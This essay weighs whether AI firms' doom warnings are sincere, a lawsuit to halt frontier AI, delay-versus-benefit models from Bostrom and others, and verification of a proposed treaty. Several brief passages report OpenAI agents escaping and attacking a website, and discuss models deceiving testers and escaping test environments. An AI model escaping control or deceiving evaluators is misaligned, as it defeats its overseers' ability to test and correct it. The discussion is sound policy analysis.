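Newport argued in *Dear A.I. Companies, the Doom Trolling Needs to Stop*, a June 2026 guest essay for the *New York Times*, that AI companies must either be acting against their professed beliefs or exploiting fear. By "doom trolling" he means solemnly describing the harms that one's own products will cause while acting helpless to prevent them. He was responding to an Anthropic report about AI that might soon design its own successors. The company favoured slowing down "if it were possible", but suggested that it would have to keep going as long as the least cautious developers did.

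Newport sees "only two options". One is that the companies really believe their systems have a nontrivial chance of causing enormous disruption, from the destruction of the economy to the end of the species. In that case, he argues, every reasonable ethical system requires them to immediately stop work on anything that might hasten such a future, and to lobby with all their resources to force other companies to stop too. He says any other reaction would be "monstrous".

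Alternatively, the companies may not be very worried and may talk about doom for other reasons. They might want their technology to look powerful before they sell shares to the public, or hope to recruit engineers from a culture that takes such ideas seriously. David Sacks, an investor and AI adviser, has suggested that Anthropic wants "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can shape and that hold back smaller competitors. Newport says that in any of these cases the companies are using the anxiety of millions to enrich a few shareholders, which he considers equally monstrous.

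He compares them to a hypothetical Ford that announces its trucks might burst into flames, then says it can do nothing because automotive technology is too important to slow down. He also rejects the excuse that China would carry on regardless. He argues that governments should manage geopolitical risks, and that another country's wrongdoing does not entitle a company to do the same. He points out that in the 1990s the American biotechnology industry lobbied Congress and international bodies to restrict the worst uses of genetic engineering, rather than rushing to clone humans before China could.

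The biotechnology example supports less than a full halt. The industry asked for limits on a few frightening uses and went on developing the rest of the technology. An AI company that followed its example might campaign against self-improving systems while still selling chatbots. Newport's threshold is also very low. It includes a nontrivial chance of severe economic disruption, which is far less serious than extinction, and it is hard to believe that every reasonable ethical system would forbid all work that carries such a risk.

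Newport himself does not want a ban on all advanced AI. He asks the companies to behave like makers of ordinary consumer products, and he wants the government to make its voluntary risk assessments of new models compulsory. He later wrote in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that "our problem is not with AI progress" but with the eccentric way a few companies pursue it. His position is consistent because he does not share the fear of extinction that he says would oblige someone to stop.

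### The accusation that the warnings are a sales pitch

The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* makes a similar case against Amodei's January 2026 essay on the dangers of AI. Seventeen days after he published it, Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. The magazine calls the essay a "pitch deck" as well as a warning, because a claim that AI is the most consequential technology in history both alarms the public and excites investors. Anthropic's moral claim to be the responsible developer also sets it apart from its competitors.

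The New Republic then compares Amodei's fears with his remedies, which included transparency laws, research into how models work internally, industry coordination, and progressive taxation. It argues that these are reasonable but too modest for someone who genuinely believes that civilisation could be a year or two from disaster. It does not dismiss him as a hypocrite, because in its view the system would prevent him from stopping, since employees would defect, investors would sue, and China would continue.

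The mismatch between Amodei's fears and his remedy is a better argument than the timing of the funding. Anthropic was seeking tens of billions more within months, so almost any major essay would have appeared close to a funding round. The mismatch has also shrunk since The New Republic described it. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that in September Amodei called for laboratories and countries to cooperate in pacing frontier AI development. This is not a ban, but it is much closer to what his stated fears would suggest.

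Other critics explain how fear of AI could help the companies that sell it. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that a technology able to wipe out civilisation will also seem capable of handling a customer's email. LaBossiere (2026), in *Will AI Kill Us All?*, suggests that frightened governments will impose regulations that rich companies can meet but new competitors cannot. In an interview for PBS's *Doom Trolling* (2026), Newport said that AI executives spent months predicting the end of white-collar jobs, softened those predictions around the time they began talking to bankers about selling shares, and then turned to talking about superintelligence.

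These changes suggest that commercial pressure affects which warnings the public hears. They fit less well with the idea that fear helps companies sell shares, since the companies would then have had little reason to drop a frightening prediction about jobs just before a share sale.

A warning can also lose a company business, even if the company meant it as publicity. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos Preview model from the public because it could find and exploit software flaws. Two months later the company released a version with safeguards. The US government then placed Anthropic's models on an export-control list, and the company temporarily had to disable access. Newport thought the government might in part have been calling Anthropic's bluff.

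Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, disputes the sales-pitch accusation. He notes that in October 2013, before the companies existed and when Amodei did not work in technology, Amodei joined a long discussion of superintelligence strategy with Yudkowsky and others. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, Amodei said on a podcast that he hoped the organisations building AI would cooperate on safety instead of racing. Alexander also cites a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. His last example is Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

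The 2013 discussion is good evidence that Amodei's fear is sincere, or at least began sincerely. The survey shows that people with nothing to sell often share the fear, though it can't show what any particular executive thinks. Alexander goes too far when he concludes that every version of the accusation is "clearly false", because Serazio's version doesn't require a plot or a lie. Serazio claims that a warning can be "both alarmist and advertising" whether or not the speaker intends it, and an old and honest belief can still be good for business.

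### Whether there are only two options

Newport's options are exhaustive only in the sense that a person either believes in the danger or doesn't. He also assumes that believers must stop immediately and that people who don't believe must be exploiting the public, and either assumption could be false.

Suppose ten power companies burn equal amounts of coal, and the head of one believes that emissions are ruining the climate. If that company closes its plants, the other nine may take over its customers, leaving emissions almost unchanged. A carbon tax would give all ten a reason to cut emissions. The head can, without contradiction, support the tax and keep the plants running until it passes. It would be fair to doubt this person if the company also lobbied for exemptions, or supported only a tax too small to affect its profits.

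Nuclear powers have behaved similarly. In 1979 NATO decided to station new medium-range missiles in Europe, while offering to negotiate limits on such missiles with the Soviet Union. Deployment began in 1983. Four years later, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that eliminated all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Americans had built and deployed weapons while offering to give them up, and they gave them up when the Soviets agreed to inspections and equal terms.

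These are examples of conditional support, a willingness to stop or slow down if rivals verifiably do the same. They show that Newport's list is incomplete, because someone can believe an activity is dangerous, seek a rule against it, and reasonably continue it until the rule binds everyone. But neither case is quite like frontier AI. No single coal plant can ruin the climate, but one AI developer might cause a catastrophe alone. A missile stays in its silo until someone launches it and may deter an attack, whereas an AI system that nobody can control would not protect the company that built it. An AI developer therefore needs a further argument that taking part in the race makes the outcome safer.

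Belief is also a matter of degree. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares suspect that many AI leaders understand the arguments for extinction in the abstract without really expecting it to happen. They write this in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, a supplement to their 2025 book on superintelligence. Their main evidence is Altman's remark in 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but that there would be great companies in the meantime. They think the remark shows what the economist Bryan Caplan calls a "missing mood", because someone who truly expected everybody to die would show some grief or horror.

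Yudkowsky and Soares also think AI researchers have become used to risks that other engineers would never accept. Bridge engineers generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years. Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25%, which is at least ten thousand times higher. They describe their account of the leaders' psychology as a guess, but it is plausible, since smokers often believe the statistics about cancer and still smoke.

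Newport moved away from a simple choice between belief and exploitation. In the PBS interview, recorded soon after his essay, he listed the commercial motives again but said that Silicon Valley's culture explained more than any of them. He said people there had normalized talk of machines replacing humanity, and that for many it was "quasi-religious". By September he was saying that AI leaders saw themselves as prophets and that their companies were acting outside their market interest. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that they spread fear to make money.

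His moral criticism can still hold after this change. Someone who half-believes that their work might kill everyone should at least find out whether that is true before continuing. But a duty to investigate is weaker than a duty to stop at once and devote everything to stopping others.

### The lawsuit seeking a halt

In November 2026 four nonprofit groups, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They asked the court to treat the companies' warnings as true and, on that basis, bar the companies from developing the most advanced models any further.

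Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) summarises the companies' warnings and concedes that "Defendants are not wrong". Its entire next paragraph is "Defendants must be stopped." It then quotes Altman, Amodei, Musk and Zuckerberg on the dangers of AI. The plaintiffs therefore start from the same belief as Newport's sincere companies, and ask a judge to impose part of what Newport says conscience already requires.

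The legal basis is California's law against unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

- letting AI systems recursively improve themselves
- building AGI or superintelligence
- deploying advanced AI that could cause a catastrophe
- deploying AI that breaks into other people's computers
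- deploying AI that its own developers may be unable to contain

The plaintiffs also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms the public's health or comfort. As of 13 November, no court had ruled on the case and no defendant had filed a response.

Leaders' warnings help the plaintiffs mainly as evidence that the companies knew of the danger. They are weaker evidence that the danger exists. Altman made his remark about great companies before OpenAI existed, so it is weak evidence about systems built a decade later. The plaintiffs say that Anthropic, in its more recent filing for a share sale, warned investors that the insurance industry as a whole may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Companies have legal reasons to disclose every serious risk before selling shares, so the filing doesn't prove that anyone is afraid. But it would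 be awkward for Anthropic to tell a judge that its leaders had exaggerated after making that disclosure.

The plaintiffs have stronger evidence in incidents such as the escape of OpenAI's agents in July and their attack on an outside website. If the accounts of these incidents are accurate, developers sometimes fail to control existing systems, whatever executives believe about extinction. The plaintiffs need further evidence to show that future systems will kill everyone and that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent it.

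Even a complete victory would do more than a company's own decision to stop but less than a ban that binds everyone. An order against these defendants would not stop a Chinese developer, or an American company the plaintiffs had not sued. Other plaintiffs want narrower orders. Claims Journal reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October, partly to bar it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. The companies also face the opposite complaint. Bot Mutiny notes that another lawsuit accuses four AI companies of illegally agreeing to slow down.

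### Why a hypocrite's warning can still be true

A doctor who smokes can be right that smoking causes cancer. Similarly, whether advanced AI could kill everyone depends on how the systems behave and how people use them, not on why executives discuss it. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, suspect that AI leaders back a slowdown for self-serving reasons, but warn that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic.

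Motives affect how much a warning should count as evidence. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is real, or odds of 1 to 9. If executives would issue the same warnings whether or not the danger was real, the reader should stay at 10%. If they are twice as likely to issue them when it is real, the odds become 2 to 9, or about 18%. Learning that executives have a selfish motive can therefore cancel a warning's effect, but it doesn't normally push the estimate below where it started.

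The exception would be if companies were more likely to warn about imaginary dangers than real ones. A comment below Newport's blog post *Dear AI Companies* gives some reason to think they might be. It points out that fossil fuel companies knew in the 1970s that their business posed grave risks, and went to great lengths to hide it. An AI company that behaved the same way would keep quiet about a real danger and talk freely about a fictional one. But this cannot explain why academics and former employees give the same warnings. Many of them have nothing to gain from a fictional danger, and some have given up money to speak, so a reader who ignores every executive still has to consider the evidence from these other people.

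### The argument in reverse

Many people reason in the opposite direction from the same facts. They argue that AI leaders would stop if they really believed their product might kill everyone. Since the leaders have not stopped, these people conclude that the leaders do not believe it and the public need not either. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball similarly urges readers to challenge extinction as a story that the AI industry has imposed.

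The reverse argument goes from what AI leaders do to what they believe, and then from what they believe to what is true. The first inference is weak. The fossil fuel companies believed in the danger and carried on for profit. An AI leader might also carry on out of conditional support, a half-formed belief, or a conviction that a rival would be worse. And if continuing to work is evidence of disbelief, resigning at great personal sacrifice, as Coxon and Kokotajlo both did, must be evidence of belief.

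The second inference has some force. AI leaders know things about their systems that outsiders do not, so if they privately considered extinction impossible, that would be a reason to worry less. It would not be decisive, because people are often too optimistic about their own projects. Yudkowsky and Soares agree with the sceptics that many AI leaders do not fully believe their own warnings, but they conclude that the leaders' estimates of the danger are probably too low.

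## How much risk would justify stopping

The fourth premise of the argument for a ban is that the benefits of advanced AI do not justify the risk. People usually defend it by pointing to the size of the risk and asking who would accept a 10% chance of killing everyone. But if a government stops AI development for ten years and then allows it, people will still face whatever danger remains. The delay helps only to the extent that it lowers the risk, and people have to weigh that reduction against what they lose by waiting.

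The largest loss from stopping AI would probably be the lives it could have saved. About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from disease and ageing, and a superintelligence that did what people wanted might prevent many of those deaths. The programmer who blogs as antirez believes AI could cause human extinction, but argues that stopping it would also harm safety in a way that is "a lot more hidden".

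### A delay model that counts only the living

Suppose that success with advanced AI would extend lives so much that living to see it matters far more than the years spent waiting. Let *p* be the chance of extinction if developers build advanced AI now, *q* the chance if they build it after a delay of *T* years, and *d* the share of people who die each year. At 170,000 deaths a day, *d* is about 0.75%.

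If developers build now, each person has a 1 − *p* chance of surviving to enjoy the result. If they wait, a person must first live through the delay, with a chance of about 1 − *dT*, and then survive the launch, with a chance of 1 − *q*. Waiting is better when

(1 − *q*)(1 − *dT*) > 1 − *p*

which is the same as

*T* < (*p* − *q*) / [*d*(1 − *q*)].

If waiting would cut the risk from 10% (*p*) to 5% (*q*), the longest worthwhile delay is 0.05 / (0.0075 × 0.95), or about 7 years. If it would cut the risk from 25% to 5%, the limit is about 28 years. But if it would only cut the risk from 25% to 24%, even a two-year delay is too long. Someone who puts the risk at 25% can therefore have less reason to wait than someone who puts it at 10%. Published estimates of p(doom) rarely include how much a delay would reduce the risk, so they aren't enough to determine how long to wait.

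The formula leaves out several factors. People alive now will die at a higher rate as they age, so a 28-year delay would mean more deaths than the formula counts, and a war or pandemic could add to them. But ordinary medicine may improve in the meantime, perhaps with help from existing AI, which would reduce the number of deaths during the delay. Success might not extend lives much. The formula also assumes that a ban would bring the risk down to *q*, and whether it would is a separate question. It treats extinction as eight billion individual deaths, with no further loss from the end of the species.

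### Bostrom's surgery

The philosopher Nick Bostrom works out a much fuller version of this calculation in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). His 2014 book *Superintelligence* introduced many readers to the danger, so his new conclusions shocked some of them. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette because everyone alive will die anyway if nothing changes.

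In his simplest version, people either build superintelligence immediately or never build it. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. If success permanently gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be around 1,400 years. Building it would raise life expectancy as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, where *x* is the risk of extinction, so any risk below about 97% is acceptable. This limit depends mostly on how long people are assumed to live if it succeeds. If success adds only 20 years of life, the limit falls to 33%.

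Bostrom then lets people choose when to launch, while safety work reduces the risk by a fixed percentage each year. Roughly speaking, they should wait another year whenever that year would lower the chance of extinction by more than the share of people who would die in it. These are some of his results:

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 95% |
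|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | launch at once | launch at once | launch at once | launch at once |
| 1% | launch at once | launch at once | launch at once | wait 14 years |
| 10% | launch at once | wait 8 months | wait 9 years | wait 16 years |
| 50% | wait 7 months | wait 2.6 years | wait 3.9 years | wait 4.8 years |

The top right cell is hard to accept, but it follows because a 5% chance of 1,400 years averages 70 years, which is more than a certain 40. Bostrom concedes that few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining life or die immediately, so he also tests less extreme assumptions. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, and safety work achieves nothing, they should never launch at a risk of 50% or more.

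The delays in the table also look too short, because Bostrom gives everyone a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year. This produces the right average of 40 remaining years, but it implies about 550,000 deaths a day, more than three times the actual number, because it brings forward deaths that will mostly happen decades from now. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, using a death rate of 0.75% in Bostrom's formula lengthens the best delay from eight months to about eleven years. The right answer is somewhat lower, since the death rate of people alive today will rise. Keeping his original death rate but assuming that success adds only 20 years of life lengthens the delay by almost as much.

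Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a finished system, because researchers can then study that system and use it to help them. He therefore favours moving quickly to that point, then pausing for months or a few years before release. In his view, a ban on building would impose the pause too early.

His advice depends on people being able to study a superintelligence safely. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström points out that testers have to run a model to test it, so they are exposed to it before they know whether it is safe. A capable enough model could also deceive them during the tests. Anyone who expects a superintelligence to escape from its test environment, as OpenAI's far weaker agents did in July, has to want the pause to start before a superintelligence exists.

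Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself, but some readers have taken it as advice. For example, Clark (2026), one of Anthropic's founders, summarised the paper in his newsletter *Import AI 445* under the heading "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it".

### Jones on wealth and longer lives

Many people hope AI will make them rich, whether or not it makes them live longer. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) asks in *The A.I. Dilemma* how much extinction risk faster growth could justify. His answer depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer, which economists measure with a number called γ (gamma). When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing, without limit, but when γ is 2 or more, wellbeing has a ceiling.

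Jones sets the scale using American regulators' figures, which imply that a year of life is worth about six times a year's average consumption. With γ = 2, life today scores 6 and life with infinite wealth scores 7. A person who could get infinite wealth immediately, and would otherwise stay at today's level, should therefore accept at most a 1 in 7 chance of death. Allowing for the growth that would happen without AI roughly halves that maximum.

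The table gives the highest one-off risk of extinction that Jones's social planner, an imaginary official who maximises everyone's total wellbeing, would accept in order to use AI:

| γ | Growth rises from 2% to 10% a year | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth, and the death rate halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Economists mostly prefer values of γ above 1, partly because the results at 1 seem reckless. At 2 or 3, wealth alone justifies only a small risk. Longer lives justify a much larger one, because doubling the length of a life can nearly double its value, while the ceiling limits how much value money can add. Someone who expects AI to bring wealth but no medical breakthroughs has good reason to refuse a 10% risk, even if that means never using the technology.

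Jones acknowledges that the planner in his model can't wait for safer AI. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) adds that option and includes ordinary economic growth during the wait. In most of the cases Houlden tried, a six-month pause that cut the yearly risk by 5 or 10% wasn't worth the lost growth. It was worthwhile only when wellbeing kept rising strongly with wealth and either the pause cut the risk by 10% or the planner cared a lot about the future. Houlden later found that a coding error had hidden some worthwhile pauses in a separate calculation of the best pause length.

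If spending money on reducing the risk made safety research go faster, a shorter delay would be enough to reach the same *q*. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that someone will build advanced AI. US agencies value an average life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than the country's yearly output per head. Allowing for the chance that the money achieves little, Jones finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk is justified in most of his scenarios, even if future generations are given no weight.

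### People who do not exist yet

Counting future generations usually makes extinction look far worse. Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million risk of extinction means 8,000 deaths on average if only the living count. If we also count the 10¹⁶ people who Bostrom once estimated might yet live on Earth, the average loss is 10 billion lives. On that scale, the deaths during a delay hardly matter, and the main reason to hurry is that something else might destroy humanity first.

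In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) argues that humanity should delay launching AGI until another year of safety work would remove no more risk than a year of other dangers adds. Suppose other dangers carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, and a successful launch would end them. If the AI risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth of its value each year, the best delay is about 29 years, and the risk at launch is just under 1%. The 0.1% is illustrative, and a higher figure would shorten the wait. Binder was surprised by how easily accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational.

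Giving more weight to future people doesn't always favour caution. In one of Jones's scenarios, where AI brings infinite wealth and halves the death rate, it raises the acceptable risk from about 30% to more than 90%, because longer lives mean a larger population in every later generation. In his simpler example, doubling everyone's lifespan doubles the number of people alive at any time, so a planner who adds up total welfare would accept a 50% chance of extinction to achieve it. It seems more reasonable to doubt this way of adding up welfare than to take that gamble.

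Commenters on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* heavily criticized Bostrom's decision to count only people alive today. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that living people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Another commenter argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he would not defend the living-only view as correct, but thought it could be part of a more plausible position.

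It isn't clear how much most people care about the distant future. A third commenter cited research by Schubert and colleagues in which participants, asked in the plainest way, did not find human extinction uniquely bad. Giving enormous weight to the unborn can also mean asking too much of the living. Shulman and Thornley note in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that it implies reducing extinction risk even if the present generation must make extreme sacrifices, and they think no democratic government could adopt that as policy. They believe ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

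### Risks imposed without consent

Häggström asks readers to imagine a taxi approaching a drawbridge that has begun to open. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sensible passenger would refuse, but the driver did at least ask. Sam Altman, Häggström writes, has asked very few, if any, of the eight billion people whose lives OpenAI may be risking.

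In *Full speed ahead!*, his 2026 reply to Bostrom, Häggström asks for democratic consent rather than unanimity, because almost no large project could go ahead if every person on Earth had a veto. He suggests a solid majority of the world's population as a minimum, and complains that Bostrom "says not a word about consent". Bostrom replied to a similar objection on the forum that working out the trade-offs can inform a decision, whoever ought to make it.

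Someone who takes consent seriously cares about who agreed to a risk as well as how large it is. That person could object to a company imposing a 1% risk, yet accept a 5% risk that most of the world had voted for. This view supports a halt until there is a legitimate way to decide, which might take two years or fifty.

A ban also affects people who haven't agreed to it. Bostrom points out that the old and the ill should generally prefer an earlier launch of advanced AI, because an 85-year-old can't wait twenty years for a cure as a healthy 25-year-old can. Many people think killing someone is worse than failing to save them. On that view, a company that causes extinction does something worse than a government that delays a cure, although a government that forbids others to develop a cure is doing more than failing to save people.

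Accepting the risk of one AI release doesn't mean accepting the risk of the next. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction a person would accept from continued AI development, and put his own at 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a number to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, extinction would become more likely than not by the 35th release.

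### Catastrophe short of extinction

So far *p* and *q* have covered only extinction. Bostrom suggests treating them as the share of humanity expected to die, so a 20% chance of a disaster that kills half the population would add ten percentage points. Suppose this risk comes on top of a 10% risk of extinction, and a delay would halve both. Then *p* is 20%, *q* is 10%, and the longest worthwhile delay is about 15 years, up from 7 when only extinction counts.

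Permanent loss of control is harder to include, because people might survive it. If everyone lived for centuries in comfort but without power, some people would call that a partial success, while others would consider it almost as bad as extinction. A future of lasting misery would be worse. Bostrom argues that since a misaligned superintelligence might spare many people, the tolerable chance of misalignment could be even higher than the tolerable chance of extinction. That follows only if the survivors' lives would be good enough to justify the gamble.

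### What regulators tolerate elsewhere

Regulators accept far smaller risks from aircraft and nuclear reactors. US rules require catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to be "extremely improbable". The FAA's *14 C.F.R. § 25.4* (2024) defines such a failure as one that nobody expects to happen even once in the working life of all aircraft of that type. That means a chance of about one in a billion per flight hour. The International Federation of Airworthiness traces this figure to a goal of fewer than one fatal accident caused by aircraft systems in 10 million hours, divided among roughly 100 ways those systems could fail.

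The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) aims to keep a nearby resident's risk of prompt death from a reactor accident below 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. Americans' yearly chance of accidental death is around 5 in 10,000, so the goal comes to about 1 in 2 million a year. The NRC also aims to keep the yearly chance of serious damage to a reactor's core, which need not kill anyone, to no more than 1 in 10,000. By comparison, Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% over a decade works out at around 1% a year, some 20,000 times the NRC's goal for nearby residents.

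The US Food and Drug Administration has no single limit on how risky a drug can be. It weighs each drug's risks against its benefits, and accepts more risk when patients are more ill. In 1999 the manufacturer of a rotavirus vaccine withdrew it after health officials linked it to one or two extra cases of bowel obstruction for every 10,000 infants, most of them treatable. But cancer patients accept treatments that kill several in every hundred.

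Bostrom's surgery comparison treats all of humanity as the cancer patient. This is partly fair, since everyone is going to die, but most people are healthy and have decades left, which makes them more like the infants. Cancer patients also agree to their treatment, and their doctors have evidence from trials that it works. Nobody has comparable evidence that superintelligence would give people 1,400 years.

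Risk limits for aircraft and reactors can be very strict partly because people have other ways to travel and generate electricity. If nothing else could cure ageing, a higher limit for superintelligence might be reasonable. But letting developers proceed without first showing what the risk is would be much harder to defend, and aviation and nuclear regulators would not allow it. Häggström thinks AI developers should carry the same burden of proof.

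### Beliefs that support a ban, a pause or neither

Someone who considers only people alive today, and expects advanced AI to greatly extend their lives if it goes well, could justify a permanent ban only if they thought extinction was nearly certain and that no amount of work could change this. For someone who expects AI to bring wealth but not longer lives, a 10% risk of extinction may already be too high. People who care about future generations could also support a permanent ban if they think humanity is fairly safe without superintelligence and doubt that anyone will ever learn to control it. Giving every individual a veto would in practice rule out the technology at any level of risk.

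A long pause suits people who think the risk is high but will fall steadily with more work, for example from 25% to 5% within 28 years. Giving weight to future generations can justify waiting decades even if the initial risk is lower. Yudkowsky and Soares probably belong in this group despite their reputation, since Bostrom notes that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. MIRI's draft treaty includes conditions for ending its halt, so it too is closer to a very long pause than to a permanent ban.

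People who put the risk at around 1%, or doubt that a delay would reduce it, have little reason to want either policy if they expect large medical benefits. Those who expect very fast progress on safety need only a short pause.

Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% is compatible with all of these positions. If five more years of work would halve a 10% risk, waiting is better even if we count only people alive today. If halving it would take twenty years, the case for waiting has to rest on future generations, on consent, or on doubt that success would lengthen lives by much.

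## Whether a ban would lower the risk

Most calculations of how long to delay advanced AI assume that a delay would make it safer. People who doubt this can fear the technology and oppose a ban without contradicting themselves, because a ban that fails or backfires would not lower the risk.

Let *r* be the chance of catastrophe without a ban, *q* the chance if a ban holds until people know how to proceed safely, and *f* the chance if governments adopt a ban and it breaks down. If the ban has a probability *s* of holding, it lowers the risk when

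*sq* + (1 − *s*)*f* < *r*.

If a failed ban leaves the world no worse off than before (*f* = *r*), even a ban with a small chance of success is an improvement, at least before counting its drawbacks. But a failed ban might do harm, perhaps because reckless developers take the lead while careful ones obey the law. If the risk is 10% without a ban (*r*), 2% under a ban that holds (*q*) and 15% after one that fails (*f*), a ban needs a better than 38% chance of holding to lower the risk. If *f* is 11% instead, it needs only about an 11% chance. So whether a failed ban would be dangerous matters more than whether a ban is likely to fail.

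Several of the objections come from a debate that the Effective Altruism Forum held in September 2023. The forum is a website for people trying to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, and many participants thought AI might cause a catastrophe. Some wanted governments to immediately stop the training of anything more powerful than GPT-4. Others preferred a conditional pause, which would start only when a model showed a dangerous ability in tests, such as copying itself to new computers without help, and end when the developer could show that the danger was under control. A complete halt, which would limit chips and research as well as training, seemed too unrealistic to discuss at length, but two years later MIRI drafted a treaty for something very close to it.

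### How inspectors would check the MIRI draft

Governments would have to find the chips before they could enforce the draft's limits on training runs and chip clusters. Scher and colleagues propose that police and intelligence agencies combine supply-chain records, compulsory reports, data on electricity use, tips from whistleblowers and inspections of suspicious sites. New chips are easier to track because only a few companies can make them.

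Tracking only new chips would be simpler, but the drafters reject this because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, however small their share of the world's total. They don't trust voluntary declarations either, because China and the United States would each assume the other was hiding chips.

Once inspectors have found a cluster, they need to determine whether it is running existing models, which the draft allows, or training new ones. At first, they would need continuous physical access to the machines. Tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips might later reduce the number of visits needed. Methods that let a chip report on itself remotely are at an early stage, and an owner could defeat some of them by refusing to update the chip's software.

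The drafters believed in 2025 that their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately. That looks optimistic, because in August 2026 IFP, a Washington think tank, was still recommending that the US government set up a consortium to develop verification tools, build places to test them, and coordinate the construction of a fully verifiable data centre. On-site inspectors can make up for some of the missing technology, but they may struggle to tell training from heavy use of a finished model, especially when a developer runs one model to produce training material for another.

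Research is harder to check, since a better algorithm may fit on a single page. The drafters think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the research they want to stop. Governments would interview these people, gather intelligence and run whistleblower programmes. Inspectors would also look for unfamiliar methods in the medium-sized training runs the draft allows, because a new method would be evidence of forbidden research. The drafters call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" and want theirs to be as narrow as possible.

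### Countries that stay outside

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. The draft is therefore meant to cover every country.

Members would get access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Non-members would be unable to buy AI chips or the equipment to make them, and could face sanctions and visa bans. If a government carried on anyway, members could turn to "other means at their disposal" to disrupt its work, a phrase broad enough to cover sabotage and air strikes.

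The threat of force is the part of the draft most likely to make a failed ban worse than no ban. Bombing a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons could start a war that kills hundreds of millions of people. But without a credible threat, a determined government could ignore the agreement.

Members would also have very little time to respond. A government that expelled inspectors from a site with 100,000 H100s could finish a run of 5 × 10²⁵ operations in about six days. The drafters acknowledge the general problem, but they chose to leave existing chips in place so that people could go on using current AI. If governments scrapped those chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild.

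The drafters concede several other drawbacks. People would lose the benefits of the banned AI systems, and the United States would give up its technological lead. Inspections could leak sensitive information. The AI industry and financial markets would lose money, and governments could abuse their new powers to track researchers and data centres. The agreement might also fail. If leaders suspected a secret project, they might have to either tolerate it or leave the agreement and build superintelligence themselves.

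### Rivals that refuse or cheat

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a slowdown in September 2026. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, as reported in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. He added that "nothing else matters" if China pulls ahead in AI. House Speaker Mike Johnson also said that a moratorium would make the US lose its edge over China, according to *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*.

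Bessent's claim that China won't pause is a good objection to an American halt that binds nobody else, because such a halt might do little more than change who builds superintelligence first. It is a much weaker objection to an agreement that stops both countries, because we can't infer from it what China would do if the United States offered to stop too.

China and the United States would want different things from a deal. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will refuse any slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States will need a threat as well as an offer. The Chinese experts Qi quotes think Americans aim to contain China both when they call for a slowdown and when they refuse one. The MIRI draft addresses this complaint by giving China equal power over the agreement, but that requires the United States to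 give up its lead. Amodei wants a slowdown that keeps the United States ahead, which the American government would be more likely to accept than the MIRI draft, but the Chinese government would be less likely to.

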